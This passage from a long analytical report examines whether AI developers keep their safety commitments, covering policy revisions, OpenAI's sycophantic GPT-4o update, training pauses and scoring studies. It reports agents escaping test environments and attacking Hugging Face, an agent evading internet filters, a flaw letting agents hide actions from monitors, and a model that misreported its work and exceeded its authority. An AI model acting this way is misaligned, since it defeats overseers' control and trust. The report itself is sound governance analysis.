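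The premise about rivals also assumes that their behaviour is fixed, which Amodei doesn't believe. In his "Race to the Top" theory, one company's responsible practices attract employees and customers, and competitors then copy those practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks after Anthropic did, which gives the theory some support. If rivals copy promises, they may also copy the removal of promises, or at least feel less pressure to make their own.

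### Was it a promise people could rely on?

Anthropic said from early on that it would update the policy. It followed its own procedure for changes, and Mowshowitz thanks it for announcing in advance that it would no longer keep the old commitment. Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic after it made these commitments and advocated the change from inside the company. He thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake.

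The critics reply that permission to revise a policy doesn't undo what people did because of it. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises others had relied on, and that this makes trust harder between companies and between companies and governments. Amodei unintentionally gives the critics some support when he writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He doesn't name the pause promise, so we can't tell how many relied on it. An employee who did can resign, but can't take back the work already done on Anthropic's models.

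The loss of trust could also make Amodei's plans harder to carry out. He wants companies and governments to agree on the pace of AI development, and each party would have to trust the others to keep to the agreement even when it goes against their interests. A potential partner could reasonably doubt Anthropic's next commitment if the company can change it without advance notice.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member favoured the new approach over being tied "to the mast". Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to make him want to steer towards them. A promise to pause is useful for the same reason, because a company with a valuable model ready for release will be inclined to find the danger acceptable. Defenders of the new approach argue that a company shouldn't bind itself if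 it may later need to change its plans for good reasons.

Anthropic had a strong case for revising its thresholds and a reasonable one for making its pause promise less absolute. Its case for no longer treating the promise as a general rule was weaker, because OpenAI's clause shows that a company can allow for careless rivals and still keep its safeguards as the default.

### Telling learning from evasion

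When a company rewrites a threshold or a promise, the timing and direction of the change, the company's reasons and the notice it gives can help outsiders tell whether it has learned something or wants to escape a rule.

| Change by Anthropic | Timing | Direction | Main reason given | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing interval, October 2024 | After missing it by three days | Looser | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones | Same day, with the lapse disclosed |
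| Insider theft, May 2025 | Eight days before a launch it applied to | Looser | Employees add little to the risk of theft | Same day, described as minor |
| Pause promise, February 2026 | Two weeks after a related threshold became hard to rule out | Looser, but with more reporting | Rivals might not pause | Same day, with a public explanation |
| Acceleration threshold, July 2026 | Four months before Anthropic declared it met | Harder to cross | To capture progress that feeds on itself | Listed in the changelog |

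Timing is the most tempting sign and the easiest to misread. Suppose a company releases a major model every 60 days and revises its policy eight times, on random dates. The chance that at least one revision falls in the eight days before a launch is:

1 − (1 − 8/60)^8 ≈ 0.68

A revision shortly before a launch is therefore unremarkable, but it is more suspicious if the old rule would have obstructed that launch. The footnote about insiders applied directly to Claude Opus 4. By contrast, Grok 4.5 would probably have met xAI's honesty pass mark even under the old grading, though xAI dropped the mark eight days before the launch.

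The release date of version 3.0 is poor evidence that a dispute over military uses of Claude influenced the rewrite. Version 3.0 appeared on 24 February, the day the US defence secretary gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its limits on those uses, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. But the demand concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, which a separate usage policy covers. Anthropic had also set at least one goal in the new roadmap by 19 February, so the rewrite was under way before the deadline was set. The wider dispute began earlier and could still have influenced the company.

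A long series of changes is better evidence of why a developer rewrites its rules than a single change, since a looser rule can be a better one. If the early rules were guesses, some should turn out too strict and others too lax, so honest corrections should go in both directions. Anthropic has tightened its rules on reporting and outside review several times, but most of its changes to rules that could stop a launch have loosened them. This pattern fits a company protecting its freedom to release models better than one correcting random errors, although growing competitive pressure could also explain it.

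A stated reason for a change is more convincing if it explains the whole change and if the company acts on it even when that is inconvenient. Anthropic acted on its reason for the July revision fairly well, since it made the acceleration threshold harder to cross and then declared that it had met the threshold anyway. The reason for the May 2025 footnote does less well at explaining the whole change, because it doesn't cover an employee who publishes stolen weights.

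Notice is the easiest sign for a company to improve. Anthropic promises to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", which lets it change the rules without warning. If it published changes a month ahead, employees and outsiders could object while the old rule still applied, and it would be much harder to revise a rule just before a launch. Anthropic could still settle the question about the May 2025 footnote by publishing an assessment of whether its security at the launch of Claude Opus 4 met the wording it had replaced eight days earlier.

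## Do growth targets and release dates win over stated principles?

Growth targets and release dates have sometimes won over stated principles, but in 2026 developers postponed several launches and training runs for safety work. An operating target can outweigh a commitment even when the commitment's wording stays the same. The best-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because the company published its own account of the decision and employees described it to reporters.

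### How OpenAI came to ship a flattering model

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which give some users a new version and compare their behaviour with that of other users. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

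OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, recalled that this was controversial at first because some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure.

Before a general release, OpenAI's specialists also talk to the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team thought HH felt off, too eager to keep a conversation going and extravagant in its praise of users. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

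OpenAI gave a different account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch. It wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The two accounts could both be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never raised it in the formal review. Which account is closer to the truth matters because managers have less excuse for ignoring a named problem than a vague unease.

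The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, but none of OpenAI's launch tests measured it, so a model could violate this principle and pass every formal check. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI's research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, wasn't yet part of the launch process.

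The company therefore had to weigh good test scores against its testers' impressions. It wrote that it launched the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and it now calls that the wrong decision. Turley was overseeing the update, but neither account names the person who made the final choice.

### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

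An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose a user asks about a bad business idea. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If w is the weight on user ratings and 1 − w the weight on the main signal:

honest answer = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer = 0.4(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.4 + 0.5w

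Training favours the flattering answer once w is above 0.5. If w starts at 0.3 and two separate changes each add 0.15, either change alone raises w to 0.45 and training still favours the honest answer, but both together raise it to 0.6, which is enough to favour the flattering one.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch this because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had trained the model partly to win. The test relied on much the same evidence as the new training signal: thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

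### The withdrawal

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained immediately. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The previous version, from late March, had some of the same fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March one. OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. The decision to keep it has attracted less attention than the launch, but by then OpenAI knew exactly what the problem was. In the company's defence, it described the restored version as more balanced,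 and going back further would have made ChatGPT worse at other things users needed.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These figures don't measure the effect of the April update, which was in general use for only about four days, and the reporting can't establish how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

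The launch fits the definition of an override reasonably well, since OpenAI followed its user metrics when they conflicted with the plain sense of the Model Spec. The fit is imperfect mainly because the Spec sets out how models should behave but doesn't promise to hold back a model that falls short. It is less clear how the override happened. Managers may have thought that happy users meant a better model, in which case they substituted the measure for the principle. Or they may have recognised the flattery but cared more about increasing daily use than about the principle. OpenAI's account supports the first explanation, and the employees' account leaves room for the second. Neither account mentions a release date that the company was trying to meet.

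### New launch rules

OpenAI responded with a new written commitment. It would formally treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

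Under these rules, the April evidence would have been enough to stop the launch. But OpenAI didn't specify how many testers must object, how serious the problem must be, or who settles a disagreement. Outsiders also can't see whether testers objected to a later model that OpenAI released anyway.

### The goal of 5 per cent more daily users

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its default model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. Some users found GPT-5 cold.

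In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite four employees with access to the company's Slack as their sources for this account.

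Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) also reports the goal and explains the pressure behind it. ChatGPT's usage had levelled off since the summer, while Google's Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. Making ChatGPT less sycophantic had reduced engagement, and OpenAI spent much of the second half of the year trying to raise it again without bringing back the sycophancy. The columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor.

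A company can increase its daily users by attracting new people or by getting existing users to return on more days. The second method rewards the quality that made HH stand out in April. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defends the company's attention to return visits by saying they show that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but in OpenAI's own study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long trial with 981 people, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This shows that frequent use is a poor sign that someone is doing well, though not that heavy use caused harm, since lonely or distressed people may simply use a chatbot more.

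Much less is known about how the goal affected the models. In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could relax some restrictions. Customers could now choose a "friendly" personality, and adults would later be able to have erotic conversations. In December he raised the alert to "code red" and told staff to delay work on advertising and shopping agents and improve the core product instead. GPT-5.2 came out a little over a week later. OpenAI reported that it responded better than its predecessor to prompts about suicide and self-harm and wrongly refused fewer requests.

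The memo is good evidence of pressure to grow, but it isn't evidence that the 5 per cent goal overrode OpenAI's stated principles. Neither source connects any specific change in model behaviour to the goal, or establishes whether OpenAI met it. OpenAI may have made the personalities friendlier in response to complaints it would have received even without the goal. If the GPT-5.2 results are accurate, OpenAI improved some safety measures while pursuing the goal, though tests on suicide and self-harm might miss a subtler tendency to keep people talking.

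Platformer claims more broadly that growth and engagement are increasingly "winning arguments" at OpenAI. Its most direct evidence is an executive's statement that Sora, the company's video app, launched with fewer copyright protections than rightsholders had expected because this made it more competitive. This is an admission that competition weakened a safeguard, but the safeguard protected copyright holders' control over their work and had little to do with severe risk.

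### The pledge of 20 per cent of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote that the company would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to the problem over the next four years.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that its allocation had never come close to 20 per cent. Kahn relied on about half a dozen unnamed sources, but Leike's statement supports their main point.

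This promise contained an exact number and was still hard to check. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. On the last reading, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team, though it had removed the obvious way of keeping it. The number also referred to a fixed amount of computing power, while the company kept growing. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would be eight times as large after three years:

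fourth instalment as a share of the new total = 5% / 8 ≈ 0.6%

A pledge that sounded like a fifth of the company's resources could therefore have ended up as less than a hundredth of them without the company breaking its terms.

### xAI's late framework and missing report

xAI promised in its draft framework of February 2025 to publish a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, put the deadline at 10 May, and TechCrunch reported a few days later that it had passed without any acknowledgement from the company. The finished framework is dated 20 August, about three months late.

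In the meantime, xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July without publishing a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, responded that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he didn't give the results. xAI published the model card on the same day as the framework, six weeks after the launch.

The missed deadline broke an explicit promise. It is less clear whether the missing report did, because developers that signed the Seoul commitments, including xAI, agreed to be open about how they apply their frameworks but not to report on each model by a set date. Together, the delays meant that when Grok 4 came out, xAI had no finished framework to set a pass mark, and the public had no results to compare with the draft. Grok 4 later scored 43 per cent on MASK, which would have passed, so the delay probably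 didn't let through a model that xAI's own rules would have stopped.

Public dates confirm both delays, so the delays are better documented than the dispute over computing power. But the dates don't show why the delays happened. xAI may have hurried to launch, or it may have assigned too few staff to the paperwork.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI responded by stopping its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest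 models intended for release.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical, which added a separate reason for delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Eleven days later, much of the work on Astra was still waiting for stronger security, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new environments first.

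The framework was only part of the reason for the August delay. OpenAI cited no clause requiring the two-week pause, and it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The company's largest planned training run, held back until 28 August, was for future versions of Astra, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Holding it back was therefore more likely to delay the next models than the one OpenAI was about to release.

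OpenAI said the cost of the new security standards was great. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

The effect on Astra's launch is harder to measure because OpenAI hadn't announced a release date that outsiders could compare with the actual one. But the decision announced in August can't have delayed the start of the release by more than 27 days, because Astra was unreleased on 7 August and began reaching customers on 3 September. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, though a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the government of its plans to delay.

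### The second pause

In September a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that an agent got past internet filters and interacted with a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and resumed on 1 October, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, while the Press Trust of India dated it to 20 September. The pause therefore lasted at most about four weeks by the first date and at most eleven days by the second.

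Before restarting, OpenAI cut frontier training off from the internet and had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI alone made the decisions to stop and restart.

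### The launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that didn't happen

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. On 28 September it shelved the release. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests the model misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking first.

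Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what work it had done. This case is better sourced than most because a named executive gave specific reasons. But OpenAI hasn't published a numerical threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell or whether the company would apply the same standard next time.

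The timing was bad for business because OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to start and Anthropic released a new model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the day the news came out. But OpenAI had begun selling GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and would keep the base of the new model for further training, so it lost an upgrade rather than its main product. It had other reasons to be careful. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

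The May 2025 launch rules closely cover this situation because they make deception and unreliability reasons to block a release. Jain's explanation fits those rules, but the reports don't mention them, so it isn't certain that the rules caused the decision.

### Anthropic's move from November to January

When Amodei announced the delay of Anthropic's next pre-training run on 30 November, he said the company would wait beyond January if it wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by then. He argued that a six-week delay is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI.

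Anthropic put staff and money into safety and security as well as delaying the model. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. All of this comes from Amodei's essay.

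The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training or will see the day it starts. Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The newsletter adds that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November, while the delayed training was invisible to customers.

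Anthropic's October share-sale filing is good evidence that the company didn't invent the delay. The filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The newsletter accepts on this basis that there was some delay. But the filing doesn't show how much of the six weeks Anthropic gave up by choosing to wait. Large training runs can slip because chips arrive late or the data isn't ready. If Anthropic would have missed its November date anyway, the decision to wait accounts for less than six weeks of the delay.

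Part of the 15.9 per cent rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement may have been unrelated to the delay. MSCI was adding the company to its global share indexes at the close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares.

### What the cases have in common

The table sets out what each case rests on. The 5 per cent goal is missing because there is no known decision to classify.

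| Case | Where the commitment was written | Who decided | Main evidence | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Model Spec | OpenAI, person not named | Company account and employees | The principle |
| 20% computing pledge, 2023–24 | Company announcement | OpenAI's leadership | Unnamed insiders and Leike's statement | The promise |
| xAI's framework deadline, 2025 | xAI's draft framework | xAI | Public dates | The promise |
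| Grok 4's missing report, 2025 | Seoul commitments, arguably | xAI | Public dates | The promise, arguably |
| August pause, 2026 | Preparedness Framework, for Astra only | OpenAI | Company statements and a White House official | Training and release plans |
| September pause, 2026 | None cited | OpenAI | Company statements | Training plans |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Launch rules of May 2025, arguably | OpenAI | Named executive | The October release |
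| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | None required it | Anthropic | Amodei's essay and the share-sale filing | The November start |

The cases in which developers let a promise slip all date from 2023 to 2025, and those in which they let a schedule slip instead all date from 2026. Developers may have become more careful, but the models also became much better at hacking, the attack on Hugging Face made a predicted danger real, and governments and courts began paying closer attention. Eight cases are too few to show which of these explains the difference. The two groups also involve different kinds of commitment, since a late document is embarrassing but an escaped agent can do damage the same day.

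A developer may delay a release for reasons other than a written commitment. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August are the only case in the second group in which a published framework clearly required a delay.

The even split of four and four reveals nothing about how often promises win. Companies like to announce that they have put safety first, and they rarely announce the opposite. Suppose outsiders hear about 80 per cent of the cases in which a schedule gives way, but only 20 per cent of those in which a promise does:

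schedules that gave way = 4 / 0.8 = 5

promises that gave way = 4 / 0.2 = 20

Companies would then have broken their promises in 20 of 25 conflicts. But broken promises may instead be more likely to become public than kept ones. A company that holds back a model for safety reasons may never mention it, while an angry employee may tell a reporter about a broken promise. If the two percentages were reversed, companies would have broken their promises in only 5 of 25 conflicts.

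The most informative comparison is between GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra. In both cases OpenAI had a new model ready or nearly ready for release and evidence that it behaved badly. It released the GPT-4o version, HH, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In 2025 the evidence against release was the impression of a few testers, and the figures all favoured a launch. In 2026 internal tests had measured the bad behaviour directly, and OpenAI had promised in writing that such behaviour could block a launch. The new tests and rules may only partly explain the different outcome, because the attack on Hugging Face had also made OpenAI far more wary of agents that exceed their authority. Still, only the people who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra had measurements to support their case against meeting the release date.

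## How can outsiders measure whether commitments are kept?

Outsiders can judge fairly well what a framework promises, and they can partly check whether the developer does it, but they can rarely show that a number caused a broken promise. The known cases are too selective to show how often developers keep their word, so several groups have tried to score developers systematically. There are three things they could score:

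- Text: how much a framework promises, and how clearly.
- Conduct: whether the developer did what it promised.
- Cause: whether a number was the reason for a departure from the promise.

The strength of a developer's written commitments doesn't show how well it keeps them. A promise only to "consider" testing models is weak but easy to keep. A developer that promises a great deal may still skip a test because the staff who ran it have left, and in that case a numerical target didn't cause the failure.

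### Scoring the text

The most detailed study of the frameworks' text is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI in December 2025 and later revised. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it never mentioned, 10 per cent for a bare acknowledgement, and up to 100 per cent for an exemplary treatment. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". The researchers published their reasons and the passages they relied on for each of the 780 scores, so readers can dispute any score.

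The twelve frameworks scored between 8 per cent (Cohere) and 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. The scores measure the frameworks against a deliberately high standard, taken from industries with decades of practice, and not the percentage of promises kept. Most frameworks explained reasonably well how the company decides whether a model goes ahead. None scored above 10 per cent for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent.

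That last result is debatable, because xAI's 1-in-20 threshold for restricted biology and chemistry queries looks like a measurable standard. The researchers may have had a good reason to score it low, but another team could reasonably have scored it higher.

To estimate what a company could achieve by copying its peers, the researchers took the highest score on each criterion and combined them using the same weights. Two of the governance criteria show how this works. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive in charge of risk and 0 per cent for having a management risk committee. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 25 and 90 per cent. If the two criteria had equal weight:

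Anthropic = (75 + 0) / 2 = 37.5%

G42 = (25 + 90) / 2 = 57.5%

best of both = (75 + 90) / 2 = 82.5%

A framework that combined the best score any company earned on each of the 65 criteria would score 54 per cent. This weakens the excuse that stronger commitments are impractical, because some company has already written each of them down, but it doesn't show that one company could carry them all out. The best score on 16 criteria came from outside the five leading developers, and a company with less capable models can promise more freely because it is less likely to have to act on the promise.

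The researchers want each company to state, as a probability and a severity, the most risk it will accept, such as a chance below 1 per cent a year of causing more than $500 million in damage. They argue that a company that states no limit still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine it. A stated limit also makes any later weakening visible. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI "substantially accelerating" research, and the next version referred only to "historical rates". Readers could see that the figure had been removed, but they won't notice if the company now interprets "substantially" more loosely.

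The researchers assessed whether a framework contained the right elements, so a company could set a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model and still get credit for having one. They also had to judge whether a passage addressed a criterion "partially", which scored 25 per cent, or "moderately", which scored 50 per cent.

### Scoring conduct

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including commitments to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and label AI-generated content. Apple signed in 2024. These commitments are older and broader than most safety frameworks, but they provide the best test so far of whether companies keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) checked what all 16 companies had done by the end of 2024.

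The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, about 76 per cent. The whole group settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with four, though it had signed about a year after the others. Companies did best on labelling and tracing AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92 per cent. Half of the companies make no models that generate audio or images and mostly got these points automatically, but the other half still averaged 84 per cent.

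The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators. Together they earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8 per cent.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. A point can also overstate how well a company kept a commitment. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was also doing something that contradicted it. For example, they credited Meta with protecting children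 because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also can't show that the commitments changed the companies' behavior. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they would probably have done that without the commitments, because it helps sell the models.

### The AI Safety Index

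The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies on both what they write and what they do. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They relied on public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. The table compares the results with those of the other two studies.

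| Company | Framework text | White House commitments | AI Safety Index 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | 1.32 (D+) |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | Did not sign | 0.65 (F) |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% | Not graded |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in every column, but this agreement is weaker evidence than three independent rankings would be. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence when it assessed frameworks, so the first and last columns aren't independent. Companies that publish a lot also have an advantage in all three.

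The index's most widely reported finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The finding is one of the firmest in the index because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new frameworks. But it concerns only the text of the frameworks and doesn't show whether the old pledges would have stopped a particular release.

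The letter grades are less firm. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score of 2.28 was just under the 2.3 needed for a C+, although one passage in the index still calls it a C+. Suppose four experts graded one of the six areas, and one of them had given OpenAI a B- (2.7) there instead of a C (2.0):

change in overall score = 0.7 / (4 × 6) ≈ 0.03

new score = 2.28 + 0.03 = 2.31, a C+

One expert's opinion in one area could therefore have prevented the drop.

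The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are truthful. Some of its indicators have little to do with whether companies keep their commitments. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that never promised to support a ban breaks no commitment by refusing. The experts' evidence ended on 3 June 2026, so it doesn't cover the later attack on Hugging Face or the pauses that followed.

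### Why the cause is hard to establish

None of these studies examines whether a number caused a company to depart from a promise. An investigator would have to work out what the company would have done if the number had been different, and most of the evidence for that is in drafts, test logs and meeting notes that companies keep private.

Published reports often give outsiders too little information to check whether commitments are kept. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that companies leave details out of their evaluation reports, which makes the results hard to interpret. It also cites a review of 20 organisations by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Few of the 20 disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented safeguards matched what happened in the real world. Vague promises make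 the problem worse, because outsiders must establish that a company departed from a promise before anyone can explain why.

The table lists the kinds of evidence that would help, with an innocent explanation for each.

| Evidence | What would suggest that a number drove the decision | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts of a policy | Staff loosened a threshold after a model crossed it | The result exposed a real flaw in the threshold |
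| Internal test results | The company ran several tests and published only the pass | The earlier tests had technical faults |
| Decisions just above and just below a threshold | The company released models that barely passed and held back similar ones that barely failed | The models differed in some other important way |
| Reruns | Staff repeated tests that a model failed but never ones that it passed | The failed tests had visible errors |
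| Policy edits close to a launch | The old rule would have blocked the launch | The company had planned the edit long before |

Decisions close to a threshold are especially informative, because a model that barely passes is probably about as risky as one that barely fails. Suppose an investigator finds eight such models, four on each side of the mark, and learns that the developers released exactly the four that passed. There are 70 ways to choose four models out of eight. If the side of the mark had made no difference to which four they released, the chance of this pattern would be:

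1 / 70 ≈ 1.4%

One developer might take years to produce eight results this close to the threshold, so the investigator would probably have to combine results from several developers with similar rules. The comparison is also unreliable if staff can turn a narrow fail into a pass, because the models that barely passed may then be the ones whose teams tried hardest to pass. To show that the numerical target overrode the written promise, the investigator would also need cases in which the promise required the opposite decision.

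The closest public example of evidence from dated drafts concerns xAI. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the company's February 2025 draft. The finished framework, released after the model, no longer contained those thresholds. This sequence is consistent with xAI changing its rules to fit the model. But the draft offered the figures only as examples, and xAI may have decided to drop them before it had any results. Internal drafts from before and after the tests could show whether it did.

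### A hypothetical audit

Suppose a developer promises to minimise the risk of misuse before it releases a model. It also sets a pass mark of fewer than 5 per cent harmful answers on a test of 400 prompts. It publishes a score of 4.5 per cent and releases the model on 20 March. An auditor then gets access to the company's records and finds this sequence:

- 1 March: staff write a test plan that doesn't mention regrading.
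- 10 March: the model gives 26 harmful answers, or 6.5 per cent, and fails.
- 13 March: staff review those 26 answers and decide that eight were harmless. The count falls to 18, or 4.5 per cent, and the model passes.
- 16 March: the company's testers report that a simple role-playing trick reliably produces harmful answers. Nobody tries to fix it.
- 20 March: the company releases the model.

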